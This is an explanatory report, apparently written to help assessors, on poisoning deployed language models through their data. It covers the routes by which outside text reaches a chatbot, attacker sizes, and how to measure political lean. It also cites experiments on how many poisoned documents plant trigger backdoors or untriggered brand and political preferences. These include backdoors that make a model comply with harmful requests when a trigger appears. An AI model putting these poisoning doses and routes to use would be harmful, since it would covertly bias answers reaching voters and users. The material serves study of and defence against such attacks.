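# Biasing a deployed language model through its data: how much an attacker needs

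## How outside text reaches a chatbot's answers

Data poisoning means placing text in a language model's training, tuning or retrieval data in order to change its answers. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs that write by predicting one token, or about three quarters of an English word, at a time. Developers take much of the training text from the public web, where almost anyone can write, and people increasingly ask chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine. A government, company or activist group that wants to shift opinion therefore has a motive to get its text into a model's data. The amount of text and the kind of access it would need depend on how the text reaches the model.

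Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, divide the parties into content creators, who publish the text; developers, who choose the corpus, train the model and write its standing instructions; providers, who put the model on the market; and end users. An attacker who poisons the data is usually a content creator and occasionally an end user.

When someone asks an assistant whether the United States should restrict foreign access to its most capable AI models, the answer depends on the model's weights and on the text the model reads while answering. The weights are numbers set during pretraining and fine-tuning, before the user asks the question. The text can include a system prompt, saved memory and retrieved web pages. Outsiders can contribute text to all five, though much more easily to some than to others.

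### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of mostly web text. The model learns most of what it knows about export controls at this stage, including the usual arguments and who makes them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company's current flagship was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports the same size range and also lists Common Crawl as a source.

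Anyone who can post on the open web can write text that may enter a chatbot's training data. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it may train on public forum and blog posts after filtering out spam and other unwanted material. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces injected text through crawling, extraction and quality filtering to its possible reappearance in a trained model's answers, and text can drop out at each step before training. A person who wrote a thousand forum posts of 500 tokens each would supply half a million tokens, at most one part in twenty million of a corpus of ten trillion tokens (own arithmetic).

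A post collected as training data has no effect through this route until the model is released, which can take months. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, and the model went on the EU market on September 3, about four months later. The gap can be shorter. Anthropic collected some of the data for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and released the model on July 23. A post that misses the collection period can only affect a later model.

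Once text is in the training data, it can influence answers for as long as the model stays in service, and it can also reach later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* also lists Common Crawl, so successive models are trained on the same archive. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra. A slant in an older model could pass to a newer one this way, although the company gives no figures from which to judge whether this happens.

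Text used in pretraining can influence answers in every product that runs on the model, for any user who asks something the text bears on. This route is also the hardest to reverse. OpenAI explains that the weights hold no copies of the training documents. Deleting the offending page therefore doesn't change a finished model. The developer can train the model further or instruct it to answer differently. But to be sure of removing the text's influence, it might have to repeat pretraining without the text, and OpenAI has described pretraining as taking months.

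### Fine-tuning data and ratings

Fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on a much smaller set of data. This data can include example answers to imitate and preferences, which are judgments that one answer is better than another. During fine-tuning, the model learns whether to take a side on the export-control question, which objections to raise, and how firmly to speak.

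Fewer people can contribute to fine-tuning data. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* lists AI trainers, employees, red teamers (people who attack a model on purpose to find its faults) and users whose settings allow it. OpenAI's vendors also create data for GPT-6 Astra. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes looser practice across the field, with organisations gathering instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source communities and struggling to vet it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that attackers infiltrate the contractors who supply such data.

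Anyone with an account on a consumer chatbot can produce conversations and ratings that the developer may later train on. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) is therefore too strict in treating every stage after pretraining as one that "arbitrary web participants cannot reach", though this is true of contractors' data.

A change to the tuning data takes effect when the developer releases a model tuned on it. Like a change to the pretraining data, it reaches all of that model's users. It lasts as long as the model is in use, or longer if the developer reuses the data. It should be easier to reverse than a change to the pretraining data, because the developer can tune the same pretrained model again without the suspect examples, provided it knows which ones they are.

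### What an ordinary conversation changes

Arguing with a chatbot does not change its answers for other users. A user who argues about export controls for an hour may well get the assistant to agree, because everything typed so far is part of the model's input for each reply. But the conversation does not change the model's weights, and the next user's input contains none of that argument.

Users' conversations can also affect a chatbot's answers through later training. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, that it may train on conversations from its services for individuals unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on data from business customers or from the API, the interface through which other companies build on its models. According to the help-centre version of the same page, if a user gives a thumbs up or thumbs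 down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if that user has opted out.

Anthropic asks consumer users whether it may train on their chats. If a user agrees, it keeps the chats for up to five years, but it does not use deleted chats for future training, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic also stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training*. A persistent user therefore has a way to influence other people's answers, but it is slow and uncertain because the developer decides which conversations to use and what the model should learn from them.

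### The system prompt and saved memory

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places at the start of every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It can include rules for discussing disputed policy. Under the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the model should be cautious about sharing personal opinions on debated political topics and may instead give a fair overview of existing positions.

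An even more direct case is a passage about export controls in the Claude Opus 5 prompt, which the blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic had suspended access to two models to comply with the controls, which the US Department of Commerce lifted on June 30, 2026. These events came after the model's training data ended, so the passage states that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". It instructs the model to confirm the facts, give a fair account of the controls and not share its opinions. If the model does not search the web, the passage is its only source of information about the episode.

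Only staff at the provider, or at a company that builds its own product on the model, write this text. To change it, an outsider would have to break in or recruit one of them. An edit applies to everyone using that product from the next conversation until someone reverses it, which is as quick as making the edit.

That speed also makes the system prompt a convenient place for repairs. Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that prompt updates had largely dealt with weaknesses in answers about suicide, self-harm and child safety, and that it was working on a fix in training for future releases. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompts in the Claude apps do not apply to the API, so a bias corrected only in those prompts would persist in other companies' products that use the API.

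Outsiders can read only some of these instructions. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search off, but not the other versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) questioned Claude Fable 5.1 and got descriptions of further sections about memory and web search. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence of what they contain, but Anthropic's page confirms that unpublished text exists.

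Saved memory works on a much smaller scale, since a successful attack affects one account at a time. The assistant keeps notes from a person's chats and reads them again in that person's later chats, until the user deletes them or switches the feature off. The user is normally the only author, but a stranger's words can get in if the assistant stores something from a page or document it was reading. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites work in which researchers planted backdoors in the long-term memory of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

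### Retrieved pages

Retrieval means looking up pages or documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to use in its answer. For the export-control question, the assistant might run a web search, add several results to its input and write a summary with links. Those pages may not have been in the model's training data.

OpenAI fetches web pages for ChatGPT's answers separately from collecting training text. Its documentation for site owners lists GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User for visiting a page when a user's request calls for it. A site can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler. If it allows both, the same page can affect ChatGPT's answers through retrieval soon after publication and through pretraining many months later.

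Anyone who can publish a web page or post on a site with user-generated content, such as forum threads, comments and wikis, can put text where a chatbot's search system may find it. Once found, the text can appear in answers without a new model. OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust after a site owner changes the file that tells crawlers what they may take. That figure applies to a site owner's own opt-out, so it gives only a rough idea of how fast the index updates and doesn't show how fast OpenAI would act against a hostile site.

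A web page can influence a chatbot's answers only while it stays online and searches keep returning it, and it reaches only people whose questions lead to those searches. A new page on a heavily covered subject such as export controls competes with newspapers, law firms and government departments, but it may have little competition on an obscure point within that subject.

A provider can end the effect immediately by blocking the domain, without changing the model. Blocking works less well when the text is in a thread on a large forum, because the provider would also lose the forum's good pages. The provider must then filter individual pages or rely on the forum's moderators.

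### Backdoors and untriggered bias

How much an attacker needs depends on the route, which determines who can add text, and equally on what the attacker wants the model to learn. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might discuss export controls fairly unless the question contains a certain meaningless string, in which case it condemns every restriction. An untriggered bias is a planted preference or belief that shows in answers to ordinary questions. A model with this kind of bias would give the case against export controls more room and better arguments whenever anyone asked about them, however they worded the question.

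People running a viewpoint campaign usually want poison that works without a trigger, because voters and officials will not type a secret string into their questions. The distinction between triggered and untriggered poison is less clear when the trigger is a word people already use. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks aimed at every input that contains a particular name, or every input that discusses political issues. Poison that activates on a politician's name would serve a campaign well, because people would use the name in their questions anyway.

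A backdoor triggered by a meaningless string probably takes less poisoned data than a general bias on a subject such as export controls. The string hardly occurs in ordinary text, so nothing else in the corpus teaches the model a different response to it, whereas the bias has to outweigh the rest of the training data on the subject. A backdoor is also easier to hide, because standard tests can miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, while anyone who asks about the policy can run into an untriggered bias. Fendley and colleagues note that most poisoning attacks use a trigger. Anyone applying published counts to a campaign of persuasion, including the well-known result that about 250 documents can be enough, therefore needs to check which kind of behaviour was measured.

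### Three sizes of attacker

Each estimate in later sections is for an attacker of one of three sizes. The sizes are assumptions chosen for convenience and do not come from a survey of real groups.

The smallest attacker is one person with ordinary accounts, who can post on forums, edit wikis, put up a website, and chat with and rate assistants. The next is a group of about ten people with tens of thousands of dollars, enough to buy domains, pay for some writing and keep up many accounts for months. The largest is a contractor with millions of dollars, a firm that a government or company hires to influence opinion. It could keep publishing in bulk, as the pro-Russian Pravda network does, and could try to place people in the businesses that supply fine-tuning data. These people still count as outsiders here, because the developer can check and reject their work.

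An insider at the developer is a separate case, whatever the attacker's budget. An employee with the right permissions could rewrite the system prompt or alter the data mixture directly. That employee might also change the training procedure, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning to distinguish it from poisoning through data alone. The export-control notice in Claude's prompt took a single paragraph, so the amount of text hardly limits an insider. How much an insider needs depends on their permissions and on who reviews the change.

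## Fixing the target: which answers, how large a shift, against what baseline

How much text an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants the chatbot to say. A group opposed to export controls on AI might only want chatbots to repeat one false detail about a licensing rule, or it might want them to recommend its think tank, favour its side whenever someone asks about the controls, or lean its way on politics in general. The number of documents needed for one of these aims is a poor guide to the number needed for another. Before estimating anything, the assessor has to write down which questions matter, which answers count as a success, and how far the share of such answers must rise above its present level.

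### Four targets, from easiest to hardest

The order below is a judgment based mostly on how much existing text the poison must compete with. It does not come from an experiment in which all four targets were tested on one model.

The easiest target is a single false claim on an obscure matter. A minor licensing exemption described on only a handful of pages is close to a data void, a question on which few reliable pages exist, so a few new pages could make up most of what the model finds. Even here, the assessor has to decide in advance how to count ambiguous answers. For example, the assistant might say that one website reports the end of the exemption but that it could not confirm the report, which repeats the claim without asserting it.

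Chatbots also make mistakes without an attacker. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 5.1% of all answers to voters' questions contained a clear factual error, and 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Counting every error would therefore attribute many ordinary mistakes to the attacker, so the assessor should count only the particular falsehood that the attacker wants.

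Getting a model to recommend a named entity is usually harder, because the name has to displace rivals that many other pages praise. The difficulty varies by subject. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) planted invented names in the search results of three research agents. Once an agent had received the planted text, it named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. A simple search for the name would also count an answer that warns people away from it as a success.

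A stance on a contested question is even harder to shift, since the model was trained on thousands of articles on both sides. If a user asks for an overview of export controls, the answer might describe lost sales for American chipmakers, delays for foreign researchers and the progress of Chinese laboratories under the restrictions, but omit the security case for the controls. Every sentence could be true, but the answer would still be one-sided, and it would suit the attacker better than a falsehood that someone could refute.

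Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this covert political bias, meaning choices that are each defensible and form a pattern only across many answers. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered to discuss particular doctrines and practices instead. Either answer might look reasonable alone, so the assessor has to give the model matching requests from both sides and compare the replies to detect the slant.

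The hardest target is a general political lean, which shows in a model's answers on taxes, policing, abortion and other subjects that divide the parties. The attacker must either supply text on all these subjects or hope that a slant learned on some spreads to the rest. A model can also shift sharply on one subject while its overall lean hardly changes. xAI's Grok 4.3 gave more left-only than right-only answers in a Washington Post test, but The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that it took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights.

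### What to count in an answer

The most common measure in poisoning research is the attack success rate, the fraction of test questions on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. It works well when the target is a false claim. When the target is a named entity, researchers often count mentions (answers that contain the name) and citations (answers that link to the planted page). These counts can differ because a model may cite a page without repeating the name on it.

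An assessor can also ask the model to choose between two named entities and record how often it picks each one. The assessor should ask in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. Forced choices can bring out a lean that ordinary answers hide. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* covers a study by the design studio Convovo, which made the models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. In the consumer apps, both chatbots declined to answer the same question. A slight preference can decide every forced choice the same way, so these percentages overstate what most users would notice. They also leave little room to measure a further push, since a campaign for the Democrats could raise GPT-6.1 Sol's figure by at most three points.

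A stance score is a number showing which side an answer takes, such as −1 if it gives only left-leaning arguments, 0 if it gives both sides and +1 if it gives only right-leaning ones. Averages of these scores can mislead. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test that put more than two dozen political questions to several models, with a 30-word limit per answer. A reporter coded the answers by hand. The shares below come from Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, and the last column is this report's own calculation.

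| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only | Average stance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% | −0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | −0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% | −0.07 |

Grok and Google's Gemini had the same average stance score, although Gemini almost always gave both sides and Grok took one side in nearly three-quarters of its answers. An assessor who uses such a score should therefore also report the full split of answers and the results for each subject.

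### Why a laboratory success rate can overstate the effect

Because a planted page has no effect unless the search returns it, Zhang and colleagues split the chance of a mention into two factors:

Pr(mention) = Pr(page returned) × Pr(mention | page returned)

With one altered page per topic, the most susceptible agent tested received the altered text in 60.6% of runs and named the invented entity in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. On a more varied set of questions about medical supplements, the rate of naming the entity after receiving the text was almost the same, at 46.5%, but the search returned the text in only 21.5% of runs, so the overall rate fell to 10%.

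The equation is exact here because the entities were invented and no agent named one without receiving the planted text. Models sometimes mention a real think tank even without the planted page, so the equation then needs a second term, Pr(page not returned) × Pr(mention | page not returned). Suppose a model names the think tank in 20% of answers without the page and 60% with it, and the search returns the page 30% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%, which is 12 points above the 20% baseline. A paper that reported only the 60% would make the attack look far stronger.

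Many laboratory papers report only how much a text changes a model's answers once it is in the training data or search results. As Zhang and colleagues point out, studies of retrieval poisoning have generally assumed that the attacker can already write to the document collection. Research on generative engine optimisation (GEO), which is writing web content so that chatbots retrieve, cite or recommend it, has mostly used fixed sets of search results. Both choices make experiments easy to repeat and let researchers avoid publishing falsehoods on the live web. Pretraining studies have a similar gap. The finding that about 250 documents can be enough to poison a model comes from experiments in which those documents were already in the training data. An outsider's chances also depend on the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on the web ends up in the finished corpus.

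### Choosing the baseline

An answer that suits the attacker is not evidence of an attack. In the table, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on four in five questions, though no campaign is known to have caused this. In a laboratory, the right comparison is a second model built the same way without the poison. Only the developer can build that second model for a commercial chatbot, so outside assessors have to rely on answers recorded before the campaign began.

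Those records have to be collected in advance. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for asking models the same questions every day or week, because nobody can find out afterwards what a chatbot would have answered last month. Their weekly monitoring suggested that GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion in September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, and returned to its usual rate a week later. An assessor who compared only those two weeks could have mistaken the change for the effect of a campaign. MIT researchers did similar monitoring on a larger scale during the 2024 US election, when they asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost daily and, according to Fortune (2025), collected more than 16 million answers.

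A model's general political lean seems to change more slowly. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok's answers moved significantly in response to Washington politics. Even so, a comparison with an earlier date should include questions on subjects the campaign did not target. If a campaign targeted export controls but answers on farm subsidies moved just as much, a model update is the more likely cause.

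The user's profile and language also have to stay the same between the baseline and later measurements. In the preprint *AI Pandering* (2026), AI-driven personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines. The personas never stated their ideology, yet the chatbots tailored their answers to it. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* describes a 37-country comparison in which models portrayed governments with stronger media control more favourably in the national language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it is reason enough not to compare English answers from before a campaign with Russian answers from after it.

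Developers often object that outsiders test the wrong product. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the election study used the API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the API and the web version and found similar results. Question wording raises similar objections and is one issue in a dispute over audits of Russian propaganda in chatbots.

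Switching off web search can help show where a lean comes from. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, citing TechCrunch, describes a follow-up to the Convovo study covering 30 races. Without search, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races, while Grok made no choice in 27. GPT's preference therefore seems to come mostly from the model itself and Grok's mostly from search results, although each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove.

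### How many answers the test needs

Because answers vary from run to run, a small sample can miss a real shift or suggest one that did not happen. For two versions of a model that give the wanted answer with probabilities p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of answers needed from each is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a shift of the given size if it is real. Detecting a move from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 independent answers per version, while a move from 50% to 70% takes only about 90. With 30 answers per version, roughly the length of the Post's test, an assessor could reliably detect a rise from 50% only if it reached about 82%. Small shifts are easier to detect when the starting rate is near zero, which is another reason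 a planted falsehood is easier to study than a shift in stance. A rise from 1% to 6%, for example, takes about 210 answers per version (own arithmetic throughout).

The answers must also be independent, which repeated answers to one question are not. If a model nearly always takes the same side on a question, asking it five times yields little more information than asking once. Many different questions work better, and putting the same set to both versions of the model lets each question serve as its own control.

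### How developers measure political lean

Developers hold their models to differently worded standards. According to *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), OpenAI wants its models to avoid political bias, Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", and Google says its tools are neutral and offer a range of perspectives.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, describes a test of about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. A GPT-5 model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

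- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing without good reason

The fourth fault covers the true but one-sided answer, since OpenAI accepts that bias can occur "even when individual facts are correct".

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, emotionally charged ones produced more, and charged liberal prompts produced the most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor guide to the answers a campaign would target. The evaluation also leaves out web search, so it does not test the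 retrieval route. Edwards objected in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025) that OpenAI never defines bias. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still referred readers to this evaluation and gave no new scores.

Anthropic measures political bias with matched requests. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), it gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with the two prompts in each pair taking opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether both received equally deep and well-supported help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this even-handedness measure, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The 2025 study also measured refusals and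 how often answers acknowledged opposing views, which the best model did in 46% of cases.

The choice of grader matters somewhat. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs in a subsample, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. Their results differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic also cautions that it tested single exchanges, mostly about US politics, and that scores may vary between runs by more than the published confidence intervals.

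Phan and colleagues measure symmetry of framing and helpfulness separately because any single score has a weakness. A model that hedges on everything treats both sides alike but helps neither, while a model that adopts the slant of every prompt helps both sides equally but still gives each user a one-sided answer. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on framing symmetry and 76.3% on helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model they tested, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. These results are much less favorable than Anthropic's, largely because the framing judge checks for 38 specific techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side.

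The Post's results were also unflattering, and the companies disputed them. Schaul reports that OpenAI could not replicate them and that Anthropic said Claude normally has more than 30 words in which to give context. According to the article, many scholars consider neutrality impossible because a middle position is also a position. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study that avoided defining neutrality by asking Americans how slanted the answers seemed to them. Readers may not notice a bias that shows only across many answers, though. Someone assessing poisoning can set much of this argument aside, because a flawed test can still reveal a shift if the questions, settings and grader stay the same before and after.

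Broad tests like these would still be poor at catching a campaign on one subject. Anthropic's set averages nine pairs per topic, so if Claude became completely one-sided on export controls and didn't change on anything else, its overall score would fall by at most 0.7 percentage points. On OpenAI's test, five prompts out of 500 could move the average by no more than 0.01 (own arithmetic). To detect such a campaign, the assessor needs several hundred varied questions on export controls alone, and a record of how the model answered them before the campaign began.

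## Counting the documents needed in pretraining data

An assessor can measure the attacker's text in a pretraining corpus as a poison count (the number of poisoned documents or tokens) or a poison share (the poisoned fraction of the corpus). For a corpus the size of GPT-6 Astra's, at more than 10 trillion tokens, the two can give very different estimates of how much text an attacker needs. If an attack needed 420,000 tokens whatever the size of the corpus, 840 forum posts of 500 tokens each would be enough. If it needed 0.001% of the corpus, the attacker would have to supply at least 100 million tokens, or 200,000 such posts (own arithmetic).

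Both figures refer to text that has already reached the corpus, but most text that outsiders post never does. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf and colleagues, estimates that a comment aimed at a randomly sampled web page has about a 0.13% chance of being included.

### The 250-document experiment

Until late 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of poison in pretraining experiments as a share of the training data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter,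 which earlier research had found to be a good use of a fixed computing budget. The larger models therefore trained on far more clean text.

For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also halved and doubled the amount of training data, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data for each combination at random positions. They trained every version three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

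Each poisoned document began with ordinary text and continued with a trigger string followed by gibberish. This was meant to teach the model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce nonsense. The researchers gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the outputs. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled.

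With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The outcome hardly changed even though the share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger model. The backdoor also became effective at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes.

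The experiment planted a backdoor that produces gibberish when a trigger appears, and none of the 72 models learned to favour a company, a party or a policy. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first tuning the model to answer questions. They tested only three document counts, so the minimum for this backdoor could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. Their largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, less than a thirty-eighth as many as GPT-6 Astra's (own arithmetic).

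### Other backdoors, and what later training does to them

The same team then tried a less crude behaviour, a trigger meant to make the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining from a copy its developers had saved at the halfway point and released. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on.

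The number of poisoned samples needed did rise when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each update of its weights. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned samples to learn the behaviour. This should matter little in a real campaign, because the poisoned texts would be scattered through the corpus.

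Earlier training on clean text did not protect the model from poisoning. The researchers poisoned copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches, and kept the learning rate (the size of each update) constant. All three copies learned the switch after about four fully poisoned batches, although the last had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

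Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages through OpenAI's tuning service, the attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number needed depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which an outside attacker would not know. In the smallest dataset, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth.

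Further clean training weakened the backdoors at very different speeds. The language-switching backdoor in Pythia faded slowly over at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining. In the Llama experiments, poisoned data placed at the start of fine-tuning had almost no effect after 100,000 clean examples.

The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples substantially weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor, and the backdoor's success rate in Pythia fell almost to zero. But this training directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted might not choose such suitable examples. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic tuning.

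### Preferences that need no trigger

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested poison that works without a trigger, as a viewpoint campaign needs. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Their poisoned documents were invented chats in which the assistant always preferred one product to a rival or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. They used 50 pairs of each kind, with 40 questions per pair for training and 10 for testing.

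After the researchers had tuned the models as assistants, the poisoned ones still favoured the planted answers more often than clean ones did, and the attack needed no trigger. One 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, responded that Texas was smaller than California.

The experiment gives no minimum for such a belief, because the researchers tested beliefs only at a poison share of 0.1% (100 million tokens). They tried smaller shares only for a gibberish backdoor, which became reliable at 0.001% (one million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). This result fits Souly and colleagues' later finding that 168,000 tokens failed and 420,000 succeeded (own arithmetic). The experiment cannot show whether the count or the share of poisoned tokens matters, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given share was always the same count.

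Graf and colleagues tested preferences with smaller shares of poison and with corpora that grew with the model. They trained models of 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text, with about 40 tokens per parameter. In each run the poison favoured one company over a competitor: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short texts that gave different reasons for the preference, such as cost or reliability, then used 40 for training and kept 20 for testing. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

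The score compares the probability a model gives to a held-out answer with the probability it gives to the same answer with the company names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means the model fully favours the attacker's company. The clean model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 52.5%. Poisoning 0.001% of the data raised the score by 11.2 points, to 63.7%. Poison shares of 0.01% and 0.1% raised it by 18.7 and 19.0 points above the clean score, so the effect had almost levelled off by 0.01%.

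The researchers instruction-tuned every model on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no poison, which removed most of the shift. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the three shifts fell to 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. At the highest poison share, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

A shift of 2.3 points is also hard to detect. If the scores were percentages of yes-or-no answers, confirming a move from 51.3% to 53.6% would take about 7,400 answers from each version, using the formula in the previous section (own arithmetic). Each score here averages 20 test questions for each of three pairs, and the results have no error bars. The true effect at this size could therefore be zero or twice the measured effect.

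These figures come from poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the speaker labels to make the text look more like ordinary writing, a 0.1% share still moved the largest base model by 18.2 points. After tuning, that model scored 0.3 points below the clean one, so the poison left no measurable preference. Propaganda on the web mostly resembles this unlabeled text, which makes it the version closest to a real campaign.

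Document counts can mislead when texts differ in length. Graf and colleagues' smallest dose in the largest model was about 520,000 tokens, not far from the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but their texts were short. If the texts averaged about 50 tokens, like the comments in the same paper's inclusion study, the dose was about 10,000 texts, with each of the 40 originals repeated about 260 times (own arithmetic). A campaign with more varied writing might do better or worse with the same number of tokens.

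### Does the count or the share decide the effect?

Graf and colleagues report poison shares, but their results allow a rough test of the count. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens is about 40 × parameters × poison share. In four pairs of runs, the two counts are nearly equal even though the shares differ tenfold. The table lists these pairs in order. The token counts are this report's own calculation, and the shifts are in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size.

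| Poisoned tokens | Model parameters | Poison share | Shift in base model | Shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 million | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 0.28 million | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
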